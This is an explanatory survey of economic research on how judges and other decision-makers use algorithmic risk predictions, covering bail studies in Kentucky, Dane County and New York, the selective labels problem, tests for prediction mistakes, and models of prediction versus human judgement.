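# How people use algorithmic predictions in their decisions: the economic evidence and theory

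## What does it mean to rely on an algorithm's prediction?

A bail judge decides, usually within minutes, whether someone the police have just arrested may go home until trial. In many American courts the judge also sees a risk score, which estimates how likely the defendant is to miss a court date or commit a new offence. A formula computes the score from facts such as age and earlier convictions. The judge may act on the score or ignore it. An algorithm is a decision aid when a person sees its output and still makes the decision. Recruiters, doctors and child protection caseworkers use decision aids too. Economists study whether these aids change decisions, whether the changed decisions are better, and whether people who overrule the algorithm know something that is missing from its data.

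Much of the evidence comes from bail decisions, partly because the law limits what judges should consider in making them. Ludwig and Mullainathan (2021), in *Fragile Algorithms and Fallible Decision-Makers*, point out that a pretrial decision should depend on the risk of flight or new crime, whereas a sentence also reflects remorse, culpability and society's sense of what the offender deserves. A prediction of rearrest therefore covers much more of what a judge must consider at a bail hearing than at sentencing.

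### Prediction, recommendation and decision

*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) describes how Kentucky judges set bail between 2011 and 2013. After a defendant arrived at the jail, a pretrial officer interviewed them and filled in a checklist, adding points for such things as a pending case or an earlier failure to appear in court. A total of 0 to 5 points meant low risk, 6 to 13 moderate and 14 to 24 high. Within 24 hours the officer phoned a judge and described the defendant and the alleged offence. The officer could also mention the risk level, but not the points behind it. The judge set bail a few minutes later.

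In June 2011 a new state law required officers to report the risk level during the call. It recommended release without money bail for defendants at low or moderate risk. A judge who disagreed had to give a reason, but a few words such as "flight risk" were enough.

The risk level is a prediction, an estimate of an unknown fact. The recommendation is an action proposed by applying a cut-off to the prediction. The judge makes the decision, which is called an override if it differs from the recommendation.

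Someone has to choose the cut-off that turns scores into recommendations, because the scores do not determine it. Kentucky's legislature set it at 14 points. At that cut-off, about 90 per cent of defendants qualified for release without money bail, while judges were granting it to 32 per cent. Albright calculates that a cut-off of 4 would have matched what judges were already doing. Following a cut-off of 2 would have made them stricter. Elsewhere, according to Ludwig and Mullainathan, the tool's builders sometimes choose the cut-offs alone, and sometimes a government agency chooses them or shares the choice. A judge who sees only the recommendation cannot tell how far a defendant is from the cut-off.

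Albright arranges the possibilities on a spectrum with four points:

1. The judge has no information from an algorithm.
2. The judge receives predictions only, as in Kentucky before June 2011.
3. The judge receives predictions and a recommendation, as in Kentucky afterwards.
4. A rule based on the algorithm fixes the outcome, and the judge loses decision authority, the right to make the final choice.

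Studies differ in which of these arrangements they compare, and a result from one comparison need not hold for another. Research showing that an algorithm predicts better than judges compares having no algorithm with following a binding rule, although courts that adopt algorithms usually leave the judge in charge. Evaluations of tools in use compare having no algorithm with one of the two advisory arrangements. When a court introduces predictions and recommendations together, the evaluation cannot separate their effects. Kentucky already had predictions when it added recommendations, so Albright could estimate that the recommendation alone made release without money bail 30 to 40 per cent more common in marginal cases.

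### Following the algorithm and being right

To find out whether a decision aid helps, researchers have to compare the person alone, the person with the algorithm, and the algorithm alone. They measure accuracy, which is the share of decisions that are correct, and reliance, which is how far seeing the algorithm's output moves a person's decision towards it.

The word "because" makes reliance hard to measure. A judge who agrees with the recommendation in 70 cases out of 100 might have made the same 70 decisions without ever seeing it. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, therefore leave out every case in which the person and the algorithm agree from the start. Their definition is a conditional probability:

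reliance = Pr(final decision matches the algorithm's recommendation | the person's own recommendation differs from it)

In a laboratory, experimenters can ask people for their own answer before showing them the algorithm's prediction, though this may tie people to their first guess. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2023) note in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* that workplaces seldom record such an answer. Field researchers instead compare cases decided with the algorithm's output to similar cases decided without it.

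A hypothetical example shows how reliance can rise while accuracy stays the same. Suppose we know what each of 100 defendants would do if released, which is impossible in practice. The algorithm's recommendation is right for 70 of them and wrong for 30. The same judge decides all 100 cases twice, once without seeing the recommendations and once with them.

| | Judge alone | Judge with algorithm |
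|---|---|---|
| Agrees with a correct recommendation | 50 | 55 |
| Agrees with a wrong recommendation | 20 | 25 |
| Departs from a correct recommendation | 20 | 15 |
| Departs from a wrong recommendation | 10 | 5 |
| **Total agreement** | **70** | **80** |
| **Total errors** | **40** | **40** |

The judge changed ten decisions to follow the algorithm. Five of the changes corrected mistakes and the other five introduced new ones, so the total number of mistakes stayed the same. A court that tracked only how often the judge agreed with the algorithm would wrongly conclude that the tool was improving decisions.

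The algorithm alone would have made 30 errors, so this judge would have done better to follow it in every case. The judge and the algorithm initially disagreed in 30 cases, of which the algorithm had 20 right and the judge 10. An ideal judge, able to tell which initial answer was right, would have switched to the algorithm's answer in those 20 cases and kept their own in the other 10, making only the 20 errors that the judge and the algorithm shared.

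Guo and colleagues split a shortfall like this into two parts. The judge made 20 more errors than the ideal. Ten of these come from switching too rarely, since even the best ten switches would have left 30 errors. Guo and colleagues call this reliance loss. The other ten come from switching in the wrong cases, which they call discrimination loss because the judge failed to tell good advice from bad. Their own benchmark is a rational decision-maker who makes the best use of the information available at the time, which is less demanding than hindsight. A judge who underrates the algorithm in general may only need to learn its track record, but that would help little if the judge cannot see where the algorithm goes wrong.

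Research on human-computer interaction usually defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice, and *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) still uses these definitions. They don't take into account what the person would have decided without the advice. Under these definitions, the judge's main fault is over-reliance, because 25 of the 40 errors agree with a wrong recommendation. But the judge would have made 20 of those 25 errors without the algorithm. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) counts over-reliance only when a person who was right at first changes to a wrong answer. By that stricter definition, the judge over-relied on the algorithm in five cases, compared with 15 in which the judge stuck to a wrong decision despite correct advice.

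How often a person agrees with an algorithm is, by itself, a poor guide to how accurate their decisions are. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) shows that if an algorithm is right two-thirds of the time and a person follows two-thirds of its recommendations, the person's accuracy can be anywhere from 33.3 to 100 per cent, depending on which third they reject.

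A randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, produced a pattern much like the invented one. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025) analysed 1,891 first arrests from the trial, which tested the Public Safety Assessment, a widely used score based on age and criminal history. The trial randomised whether the judge saw the assessment and its recommendation before choosing between cash bail and release on a promise to return. Seeing the recommendation raised the judge's agreement with it by about 5.6 percentage points (standard error 2.0) but did not significantly change the rate of mistaken decisions. The judge still went against the recommendation in roughly three cases out of ten. This seems to have done no harm, since the recommendations alone would have imposed cash bail needlessly more often than the judge did. The data are interim, and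 Ben-Michael and colleagues present the results as an illustration of their method rather than as the trial's final results.

### Selective labels

No real court could fill in the table above. After releasing a defendant, a court can eventually learn whether that was a mistake, but if the judge keeps the defendant in jail, nobody learns what would have happened otherwise. Outcomes are therefore available only for the cases that earlier decisions made observable. Lakkaraju and colleagues named this difficulty in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), using "label", the machine-learning word for the outcome an algorithm tries to predict. It also arises in hiring, because a firm sees the performance only of the applicants it hired.

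D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls encountering the problem while consulting for a company that was exploring automated decisions on small loans. When a loan officer had approved a loan that the algorithm would have refused, repayment records showed which of them was right. There were no such records for loans that the officer had refused and the algorithm would have approved, although these were the cases that mattered for extending credit to more people.

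We can assume that jailed defendants would have behaved like released ones with similar files only if the judge had no private information, meaning facts that the judge can see and the algorithm cannot. Two defendants with identical records may look different in the courtroom, and the judge may have jailed one for that reason. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) suggests learning from the experts' own decisions where they consistently agree, which is sensible only if their agreement reflects expertise and not a shared mistake.

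Economists have made more use of the way some courts assign cases to judges. The assignment is close to random, so lenient and strict judges face similar defendants. Judges differ greatly in leniency. Ludwig and Mullainathan report that in New York City, the most lenient fifth of judges released defendants at a rate nearly 25 percentage points higher than the strictest fifth did.

Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants and a strict judge releases 80 of 100. An algorithm then picks the ten riskiest of the lenient judge's 90 to detain. Because all 90 were in fact released, we know how the remaining 80 behaved. If fewer of them missed court or committed crimes than of the strict judge's 80, then the algorithm, starting from the lenient judge's releases, chose whom to detain better than the strict judge did. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues,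 2017) used the near-random assignment of defendants to judges to estimate how much bail decisions could improve.

The method can test an algorithm that jails more people than the lenient judge, but it cannot show what would happen if the algorithm released someone that judge had jailed. The ten people the lenient judge jailed also stay in jail throughout the exercise, so the algorithm's results benefit from whatever the judge noticed about them.

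Researchers can also deal with unseen errors by randomising whether the judge sees the score, as in Dane County. The unseen errors there are the harmless people who had to post cash bail. Ben-Michael and colleagues show that a researcher can measure how the score changes the number of these people without knowing the total. Because cases are assigned at random, the two groups contain the same unknown number of harmless people on average. If the judge releases 60 of them per 100 cases without the score and 57 with it, the score has put three more harmless people per 100 cases on cash bail. This reasoning holds as long as the score affects defendants only through the judge's decision. For the algorithm deciding alone, the researcher can estimate only a range, because nobody observes how defendants would have behaved after release in cases where the judge demanded cash but the algorithm would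 have released them.

### Two meanings of complementarity

Many writers on decision aids hope that people and algorithms will be complementary, but the word has two meanings. Economists call two inputs complements if having more of one raises the value of adding more of the other, and substitutes if it lowers that value. Computer scientists usually mean that a person and an algorithm perform better together than alone. Guo and colleagues require the pair to beat the better of the two working alone, and that margin is the joint gain. Schoeffer and colleagues require only that the pair beat the algorithm alone, which is easier when the algorithm is poor. In Dane County, the judge imposed fewer needless cash bails with the score than the score alone would have, but did no better than without it. On that measure, the pair passes Schoeffer and colleagues' test but shows no joint gain.

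A doctor and an algorithm can be substitutes and still produce a joint gain, meaning that they do better together than either does alone. Suppose guessing gets 50 of 100 diagnoses right, a doctor gets 60, an algorithm gets 70, and the doctor with the algorithm gets 75. The joint gain is the five extra correct diagnoses over the algorithm alone. But the algorithm adds 20 correct diagnoses when the alternative is guessing and only 15 when there is already a doctor, so the two are substitutes, because having the doctor lowers the value of having the algorithm.

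Complements can also fail to produce a joint gain. Suppose training a caseworker raises the number of correct decisions from 60 to 62 with an old algorithm, and from 61 to 68 with a new one that gets 72 right by itself. Training is more valuable with the better algorithm, so an economist would call the two complements. But the agency would make fewer mistakes by using the new algorithm alone. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb use the economist's meaning when they ask whether better prediction raises the value of human judgement, whereas experiments that compare a person using an algorithm with each of them alone test for a joint gain.

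### From psychology to economics

Researchers were comparing experts' predictions with those of formulas long before machine learning. *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, published by the psychologist Paul Meehl in 1954, reviewed about twenty studies that compared trained clinicians' forecasts with those of simple statistical rules. The rules did as well or better in nearly all of them, and decades of later research have found the same on average in many fields. In the 1970s Robyn Dawes studied formulas fitted to an expert's own past ratings. These formulas often predicted outcomes better than the expert did, because they applied the expert's weights consistently.

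Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey offered one reason people did not use formulas that predicted well in their 2015 experiments on what they called algorithm aversion. People who had watched an algorithm make mistakes became less willing to bet on it, even when they had also seen it outperform a human forecaster. In 2019, Logg, Minson and Moore reported the opposite tendency, which they called algorithm appreciation. People gave the same advice more weight when they believed it came from an algorithm rather than from other people. This preference weakened when the alternative was their own estimate, and experienced forecasters gave the algorithm less weight than lay people did, which made them less accurate. Both papers came out before most people had everyday experience of talking to an AI model.

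The phrase "algorithm aversion" suggests that departing from the algorithm is a mistake. Ludwig and Mullainathan object that the person may have private information. In principle, they propose, one could test whether a judge was right to override an algorithm by giving the algorithm everything the judge knew. If its recommendation changed to match the judge's decision, the judge was right. If it stayed the same, the judge had more facts but drew the wrong conclusion from them.

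Economists have also studied what decision-makers stand to lose from a mistake. In Albright's model, a judge who releases someone who then commits a crime takes the blame for a visible mistake. Needless detention brings the judge less blame because nobody can observe what the defendant would have done if released (the selective labels problem), so nobody can prove the detention was needless. A recommendation to release lets the judge share the blame with whoever wrote it, so it can change decisions even when it gives the judge no new information about the defendant.

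Albright could use Kentucky's high-risk defendants as a comparison group because they received no recommendation either before or after June 2011. Any general change in judges' attitudes should have affected their cases too. But the law also made it compulsory to mention the risk level, which some judges may have been hearing for the first time. Albright estimated that judges were already using risk levels in about 80 per cent of cases before the law, and adjusted the results for the rest.

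## How much better could bail decisions be if they followed predictions?

Albright's results show that a recommendation can change judges' decisions, but the potential benefit depends on how many mistakes judges were already making. The best-known estimate comes from a 2018 paper in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*, in which Kleinberg and colleagues compared judges' decisions in New York City with what would have happened if courts had released defendants strictly in order of predicted risk. They estimate that this approach could cut missed court dates by up to 24.7 per cent without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9 per cent without more missed court dates.

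### The data and the algorithm

The records cover 1,460,462 cases from arrests in New York City between November 2008 and November 2013. Many never reached a bail decision, because the police issued a ticket with a court date or the case ended at the first hearing. Kleinberg and colleagues dropped those and kept 758,027. Judges released 73.6 per cent of the defendants in the remaining cases. Of those released, 15.2 per cent missed a court date, and the police rearrested 25.8 per cent before their case ended.

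New York was one of a handful of states where the law required judges to consider only whether a defendant would return to court, not whether they might commit a new offence. The algorithm therefore predicts failure to appear. The study uses "crime" as shorthand for this outcome, so its 24.7 per cent reduction in crime is a reduction in missed court dates.

The algorithm uses the defendant's age, current charge and criminal record, including earlier failures to appear, but not race. The judge has more information than the algorithm, whose data describe only the most serious charge in detail. The judge sees all the charges, how the defendant behaves and what they are wearing, usually the clothes they were arrested in.

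The prediction method is called gradient-boosted decision trees. A decision tree sorts defendants with a series of questions, such as whether they have missed court before, and assigns the same risk to everyone who ends up on the same branch. Boosting builds many small trees one after another. Each new tree corrects some of the error that the earlier ones left, and the final prediction combines them all. The measure of error for one defendant is

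L = −[y × log(m) + (1 − y) × log(1 − m)]

where m is the predicted probability of missing court, and y is 1 if the defendant missed court and 0 if not. Suppose a defendant turns up. A prediction of 10 per cent then costs 0.11, and a prediction of 90 per cent costs 2.30, so confident mistakes are the expensive ones.

With enough trees, an algorithm can fit the quirks of its training cases so closely that it predicts new cases badly. To guard against this, Kleinberg and colleagues trained the algorithm on 443,751 cases and tested it on 110,938 others. They chose the number and depth of the trees by repeatedly building the algorithm on four-fifths of the training cases and checking it on the remaining fifth. They also set aside another 203,338 cases until the final draft, so that they could not tune the method to those cases even by accident. Logistic regression, an older technique in which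 the researcher chooses the form of the equation in advance, also did better than the judges, but the gain from boosted trees was 25 per cent larger.

### Whom do strict judges jail?

The algorithm predicted that the riskiest 1 per cent of defendants had a 62.6 per cent chance of missing court. Judges released 48.5 per cent of them. Of those released, 56.3 per cent missed court, the police rearrested 62.7 per cent, and 4.8 per cent went on to commit murder, rape or robbery. The released defendants missed court slightly less often than predicted, so the judges may have had some useful information that the algorithm lacked, but not much.

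Jailing all of this small group would have prevented only about 2 per cent of the city's missed court dates. The releases also don't prove that judges misjudged the risk. A judge who thinks jail does great harm might release someone they expect to miss court. The records contain the judge's decision but not the judge's prediction, so a judge with a high threshold for jailing people can look the same as one who underestimates the risk.

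To tell the two apart, Kleinberg and colleagues compared whom lenient and strict judges jail. Cases were assigned almost at random, so they grouped judges who sat in the same courthouse in the same month and on the same day of the week, and sorted them into fifths from the most lenient to the strictest. If all judges ranked defendants correctly by risk and differed only in how much risk they accepted, a strict judge would jail everyone a lenient judge would jail, plus the riskiest of the people the lenient judge would release.

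Actual judges did not jail defendants strictly in order of predicted risk. The second most lenient fifth of judges could have reached their jailing rate by adding the riskiest 12.0 per cent of defendants to those whom the most lenient fifth jailed. Only 33.2 per cent of the extra people they jailed came from that group, and the rest came from across the risk range. Stricter judges followed the same pattern, and their results were worse than they could have been, as the following comparison with the most lenient fifth shows.

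| | Extra people jailed per 100 defendants | Reduction in missed court dates |
|---|---|---|
| What stricter judges did | 13.0 | 18.7% |
| Jailing by predicted risk, for the same reduction | 6.3 | 18.7% |
| Jailing by predicted risk, for the same number jailed | 13.0 | 32.9% |

To achieve the reduction they did, stricter judges jailed about twice as many extra people as they needed to. These figures don't rely on guesses about what jailed defendants would have done, because the exercise only adds people to jail whom lenient judges had released. Kleinberg and colleagues also checked whether the most lenient judges were unusually good at screening out the riskiest defendants, and concluded that this did not explain the result.

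### Re-ranking every defendant

The headline figures come from a more ambitious simulation. It releases defendants in order of predicted risk, starting with the lowest, until it has released as many people as the judges did. This means jailing some defendants whom the judges released and releasing some whom they jailed. Because of the selective labels problem, there are no outcomes for the defendants whom the judges jailed. Kleinberg and colleagues filled in (imputed) the missing outcomes using those of defendants with similar files who were released by the judges.

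Out of 1,000 defendants, the judges released about 736 and jailed 264, and about 112 of those released missed court. If the court still jailed 264 people but chose those with the highest predicted risk, about 84 of those released would miss court. The court could also jail only about 153 people and still have about 112 miss court. Kleinberg and colleagues report both ends of this range because choosing between them depends on how society weighs jail against missed court dates.

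Imputation can make re-ranking look better than it is. Suppose 100 defendants have similar files and the judge releases 80 of them, of whom 8 miss court. Imputation assigns the other 20 the same 10 per cent rate, for an estimated 2 more missed court dates if they were released. But if the judge jailed those 20 for a good reason that is absent from the file, and their true rate is 30 per cent, releasing them would add 6 missed court dates.

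Outcomes for defendants released by lenient judges help here too, so the main uncertainty is about defendants whom even the most lenient judges jailed. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judicial decisions, explains that Kleinberg and colleagues dealt with these defendants by running the simulation under a range of assumptions about how much judges saw that was not in the data. The gains remained even under fairly extreme assumptions, although their size depends on which assumption is right. We can therefore be more confident that judges rank defendants badly than that the figures of 24.7 and 41.9 per cent are accurate.

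The study compares the algorithm with judges who already had a simple decision aid, a release recommendation from the New York City Criminal Justice Agency, a local non-profit organisation. The agency based its recommendation on a six-item checklist, which covered whether the defendant had a phone, a local address, and a job or other full-time activity, whether they had open cases or earlier warrants for missing court, and whether they expected anyone to come to court to support them. At least one part of the checklist seems to have been weak. When the city later commissioned a replacement, researchers studied records from more than 1.6 million arrests and found that the question about expecting someone at the hearing had no predictive value, according to the Mayor's Office of Criminal Justice's *Algorithm Helps New York Decide Who Goes Free Before Trial*.

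These gains are all potential, because the simulated court follows the algorithm's ranking in every case. Kleinberg and colleagues expected courts to use such predictions as decision aids, but they left the question of whether judges would comply outside the scope of their study. No judge in the study saw the algorithm's output, so it provides evidence about how much bail decisions could improve but not about how much judges would rely on the predictions.

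### The predicted judge

Judges rank defendants badly even though they have more information than the algorithm. To find out why, Kleinberg and colleagues trained a second algorithm on the same files to predict whether a judge would release a defendant, rather than whether the defendant would miss court. They then ranked defendants by how likely judges were to release them and simulated a court that released them in that order. This "predicted judge" uses only the files, without anything judges observe in person, and its only information about risk comes from the judges' own decisions.

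The predicted judge did better than real judges by a wide margin. A real judge departs from the predicted judge only because of something that is not in the file. Economists would usually assume that this is private information, such as learning from a defence lawyer that the defendant has just started a new job. But if such information explained the departures, real judges would do better than the predicted judge, which lacks it.

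The notation in *Man and machine* helps explain this result. A judge forms a prediction by applying some rule (g) to recorded facts (X), private information (U) and noise (ε), meaning irrelevant signals such as the judge's mood or the defendant's appearance. The predicted judge leaves out U and ε but keeps g, including any mistakes that judges have in common, such as giving too much weight to the current charge. Leaving out U and ε together improves the decisions, so the noise must harm them more than the private information helps. Dawes's formulas, fitted to experts' own ratings, beat the experts for a similar reason.

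Judges may still have useful private information. The test measures only the net effect, so a judge with valuable facts would fail it if distracting impressions did more harm than the facts did good. Some of the apparent noise may also be disagreement between judges. Suppose one judge is always strict about drug charges and another is always strict about theft. Each is consistent, but a model fitted to both would leave some of the variation in their decisions unexplained, and averaging their views might produce a better ranking than either judge's own.

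Judges in Harris County, Texas, do seem to differ in this way. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) finds that they decide in distinct ways, and describes rules for when particular judges will disagree. The researchers also read the hearing records and police paperwork for a sample of decisions that the data could not explain, and found a concrete explanation for each. Some files contained errors, some omitted charges from outside the county, and in the remaining cases the judge had mentioned details that the database did not record.

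A decision that the recorded data can't explain may still have a reason. If a database wrongly omits an earlier conviction that the judge knows about, for example, the judge has private information. But a judge's reason for a decision may not be a good predictor. A detail from the hearing may make a strong impression and still do little to predict whether the defendant would return to court. In the New York study, the unrecorded influences made decisions worse on balance.

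### Race, violent crime and other places

Judges may care about things other than missed court dates, so an algorithm that reduces missed court dates might worsen something else they value. Kleinberg and colleagues call this omitted payoff bias. They chose to study bail partly because the law recognizes few legitimate aims for these decisions, and they then checked the aims they were most likely to have left out.

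One concern is racial equity, because re-ranking defendants could have sent more African-American and Hispanic people to jail. These groups made up 48.8 and 33.3 per cent of defendants in the data. The algorithm does not use race, but other inputs, such as the criminal record, may be correlated with it. "Human Decisions and Machine Predictions" found that a suitably designed re-ranking could reduce missed court dates, the jail population and racial disparities at the same time.

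New York judges may also have considered public safety, whatever the law said, releasing some people who were likely to miss court because they seemed harmless and jailing others because they seemed dangerous. An algorithm trained only on missed court dates would then ignore part of what judges were trying to prevent. But releasing people in order of the algorithm's predicted risk, lowest first, also reduced every category of crime, including the most violent, because the people who miss court are often the same people who commit new offences. When Kleinberg and colleagues trained the algorithm on violent crime instead, they found that it could cut murders, rapes and robberies by 57.3 per cent without jailing more people.

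New York's law and its checklist were unusual, so "Human Decisions and Machine Predictions" repeats the analysis with 151,461 felony defendants arrested between 1990 and 2009 in 40 large urban counties. Most of these places ask judges to consider the risk of new offences as well as flight, so the algorithm predicted whether a defendant would either miss court or be rearrested. The gains were smaller but still substantial. Choosing whom to release by predicted risk could reduce missed court dates and rearrests by 18.8 per cent at the same release rate, or jail 24.5 per cent fewer people with no increase in either.

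They reached the same conclusion after considering whether crowded jails had limited how many defendants judges could detain, and after training the algorithm on one period and testing it on a later one.

These checks cover only aims that researchers can measure. A judge might also be lenient towards young defendants, or towards a parent whose children would otherwise go into care. Rambachan (2024), in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, developed a test that allows judges to have some of these preferences and any amount of private information.

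### Rambachan's test for prediction mistakes

In a 2022 draft of the article, Rambachan shows that to pool all the judges and compare them with one algorithm, Kleinberg and colleagues had to assume that the judges have the same aims, that those aims don't depend on the kind of defendant, and that the judges don't differ in their private information. If any of these assumptions fails, comparing strict and lenient judges could mislead. For example, if a strict judge is especially hard on theft and a lenient one is especially hard on drugs, the strict judge will jail some low-risk defendants charged with theft whom the lenient judge would release, even if both predict risk perfectly.

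Rambachan therefore examines judges one at a time. Suppose a judge believes that a defendant will miss court with probability p. Call the cost of releasing someone who misses court R, and the cost of jailing someone who would have turned up D. Release is the better choice if its expected cost is lower:

p × R < (1 − p) × D, or equivalently p < D / (R + D)

The right-hand side is the judge's threshold. A judge who considers a missed court date four times as bad as a needless detention has a threshold of 1/5, and releases anyone whose risk is below 20 per cent. Researchers don't know the threshold, but they can assume it is the same for all defendants who share certain characteristics, such as race and age group. Under this assumption, the rest of the file, including the criminal record, can affect the judge's estimate of risk but not the threshold.

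This has a consequence that researchers can check. Within a group of the same race and age, everyone the judge releases should have a risk below the threshold, and everyone the judge jails should have a risk above it. So if we divide the group by criminal record, no released subgroup should miss court more often than any jailed subgroup would have:

highest rate among released subgroups ≤ lowest possible rate among jailed subgroups

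"Possible" means that the researcher gives the judge the benefit of the doubt by assuming the highest rate of missed court dates for each jailed subgroup that is consistent with the data. Suppose that, among defendants under 25, a judge releases some with long records, and 45 per cent of them miss court. The same judge jails some with clean records, of whom at most 30 per cent could have missed court. Releasing the first group implies a threshold of at least 45 per cent, while jailing the second implies one of at most 30 per cent, so no single threshold fits both decisions. Private information cannot explain this either, because if it had been accurate and the judge had used it well, the people released would have been less likely to miss court than the people jailed.

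Upper limits like this 30 per cent again come from lenient judges. For example, a strict judge and a lenient judge might each see 100 similar defendants. The strict judge releases 70, and 14 miss court. The lenient judge releases 90, and 20 miss court. Even if all 10 whom the lenient judge jailed would have missed court, at most 30 in each group would miss court if everyone were released. Since 14 of the strict judge's defendants missed court after release, at most 16 of the 30 that judge jailed would have done so, or 53 per cent. Without the lenient judge, the limit would be 100 per cent and no judge could fail the test.

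*Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data* (Rambachan and Ludwig, 2024) reports results for the 25 judges who heard the most cases, at least 5,000 each. The cases come from the same records that Kleinberg and colleagues used, restricted to black and white defendants, so the paper is a stricter analysis of the same evidence, not a replication in a new place. To get large enough subgroups, Rambachan and Ludwig sorted defendants into ten bands of predicted risk, using an algorithm trained on other judges' cases.

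About half of the 25 judges failed the test at the usual 5 per cent significance level. With that many tests, a few judges may fail by chance. After a correction for this, the share was between 20 and 32 per cent (five to eight judges), depending on which characteristics could affect the threshold. Rambachan describes 20 per cent as a lower bound, because the test assumes the most favourable private information possible, so a judge can make many mistakes and still pass.

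The failure rate was much higher, at least 64 per cent, when the outcome also included rearrest. This figure is harder to interpret because judges were supposed to ignore the risk of new offences under New York law. When Rambachan and Ludwig allowed for the possibility that judges weigh missed court dates, violent offences and other offences separately, the figure returned to at least 20 per cent.

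The judges who failed all treated low-risk and high-risk defendants as though the difference in risk between them were smaller than it was. Each judge's clearest violation was among defendants in the two safest or two riskiest bands, and usually among black defendants. No judge failed in the six middle bands. This fits well with Kleinberg and colleagues' findings. If a judge gives weight to irrelevant impressions, the file has less influence on the decision, and very safe and very risky defendants are treated more similarly than they should be.

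The test still depends on an assumption about what judges want. Rambachan proves that if every fact about a defendant could change the threshold, any pattern of decisions would be consistent with perfect prediction. The assumption could realistically fail for single parents with no childcare. They are more likely than others to miss court, but jailing them also does more harm, so a judge may release them while predicting their behaviour correctly. If such parents were common among the high-risk defendants whom judges released, and their circumstances were not in the data, the test would count deliberate mercy as a mistake. Rambachan and Ludwig acknowledge this problem and try several versions of the assumption, but none removes the problem entirely. Their cases also predate 2019, when New York changed the rules on when judges may set bail.

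Rambachan's draft also estimates what would happen if an algorithm replaced the judges who failed the test. It scores each policy by a weighted sum of missed court dates and detentions. Since no one knows whether jailed defendants would have missed court if released, it compares the worst scores consistent with the data, which is more cautious than imputing an outcome for everyone. Replacing these judges only in the safest and riskiest cases, where they made their mistakes, never did worse than leaving them in charge and improved the worst-case score by up to 20 per cent. Replacing them in every case improved that score with some weights but lowered it by as much as 25 per cent with others.

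## When does better prediction make human judgement more valuable?

Rambachan's test lets judges weigh a missed court date against a needless detention however they like, but it assumes that they already know how much each mistake matters to them. In models by Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb, economists at the University of Toronto, people instead have to work out how good or bad each action would be in each situation. The economists call this work judgement, and they ask whether it becomes more or less valuable as algorithms get better at predicting which situation has arisen.

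*Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity* (2019) gives the example of a bank that must approve or refuse a credit card payment. If the bank knew for certain whether the payment was fraudulent, the decision would be easy. Otherwise, it also needs to know the cost of refusing a genuine customer and the cost of approving a fraudulent payment. Suppose an algorithm puts the chance of fraud at 8 per cent, and a fraudulent payment costs the bank $200. Approving then costs $16 on average. If refusing a genuine customer costs $10 in lost business, refusing costs $9.20 on average, so the bank should refuse. If it costs $30, refusing costs $27.60 on average, so the bank should approve. The prediction is the same in both cases, so the right decision depends on the cost of refusing a genuine customer.

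Radiology can similarly be divided into prediction and judgement. An algorithm might assign a mass in a patient's liver a 66.6 per cent chance of being benign, a 33.3 per cent chance of being malignant and a 0.1 per cent chance of not being real. Someone still has to judge what a biopsy or doing nothing would be worth in each case. Agrawal and colleagues point out that the treating doctor may be better placed to do this than the radiologist. The radiologist therefore may not benefit even if better prediction makes judgement more valuable.

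### Hidden opportunities and hidden costs

*Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) presents the simpler of their two models. A person chooses between a safe action, which always pays S, and a risky one, which pays R in a good state of the world and r in a bad one. The two states are equally likely. For example, a firm might be deciding whether to open a new shop, where the good state is strong local demand. On average the risky action pays less than the safe one, so without a prediction the person chooses the safe action. An algorithm reveals the true state with probability e and otherwise reveals nothing, so a higher e means better prediction.

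Let R = 10, S = 6 and r = −3. The risky action then pays 3.5 on average, so a person with no prediction prefers the safe action, which pays 6. With a perfect prediction (e = 1), they take the risky action in the good state and the safe one in the bad state, and earn 8 on average. Better prediction leads people to take risks more often, because they can tell when a risk is worth taking.

The risky action may also have features that the algorithm cannot detect. In the good state, a hidden opportunity raises the payoff by Δ with probability ρ/2, and a hidden cost lowers it by Δ with the same probability. The manager of the new shop might know that a popular gym is about to open next door, or that roadworks will soon block the street. In this model, judgement means noticing such things. When one is present, the person notices it with probability g if it is an opportunity and b if it is a cost.

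Suppose ρ = 0.5 and Δ = 6. In the good state, the risky action yields 16 a quarter of the time, 4 a quarter of the time, and 10 half the time.

Judgement has value only when it changes the decision. Without a prediction, the person plans to play safe. Noticing a hidden cost doesn't change that plan, but noticing a hidden opportunity does, because the risky action then yields 6.5 on average (the mean of 16 and −3), compared with 6 for the safe action. If the algorithm has revealed that the state is good, the person plans to take the risky action. Noticing an opportunity then makes no difference, but noticing a cost makes them switch to the safe action, because the risky one would yield only 4. The table gives the average payoffs.

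| What the person notices | No prediction | Perfect prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing hidden | 6 | 8 |
| Every hidden opportunity | 6.125 | 8 |
| Every hidden cost | 6 | 8.25 |

For any level of prediction and judgement, the expected payoff is

e × {½[R + b(ρ/2)(S + Δ − R)] + ½S} + (1 − e) × {S + g(ρ/2)[½(R + Δ + r) − S]}

To see whether prediction and judgement are complements, we can calculate how much the value of noticing something changes as e goes from 0 to 1:

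- for hidden opportunities: −(ρ/2)[½(R + Δ + r) − S] = −0.25 × 0.5 = −0.125
- for hidden costs: (ρ/4)(S + Δ − R) = 0.125 × 2 = +0.25

Better prediction is therefore a substitute for spotting opportunities and a complement to spotting costs. (The working paper's proof leaves out a factor of one half in the second expression, which would make it 0.5. The sign is the same, and a later proof in the paper has the right factor.)

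In this example, better prediction raises the value of someone who is equally good at spotting both, because the two effects add up to +0.125. Agrawal and colleagues show that this happens whenever S − r is more than twice R − S, so that the risky action has more than twice as much to lose as to gain, compared with the safe one. The example narrowly meets this condition, since S − r is 9 and twice R − S is 8. If the bad state paid −1 instead of −3, prediction would be a substitute for this person's judgement overall.

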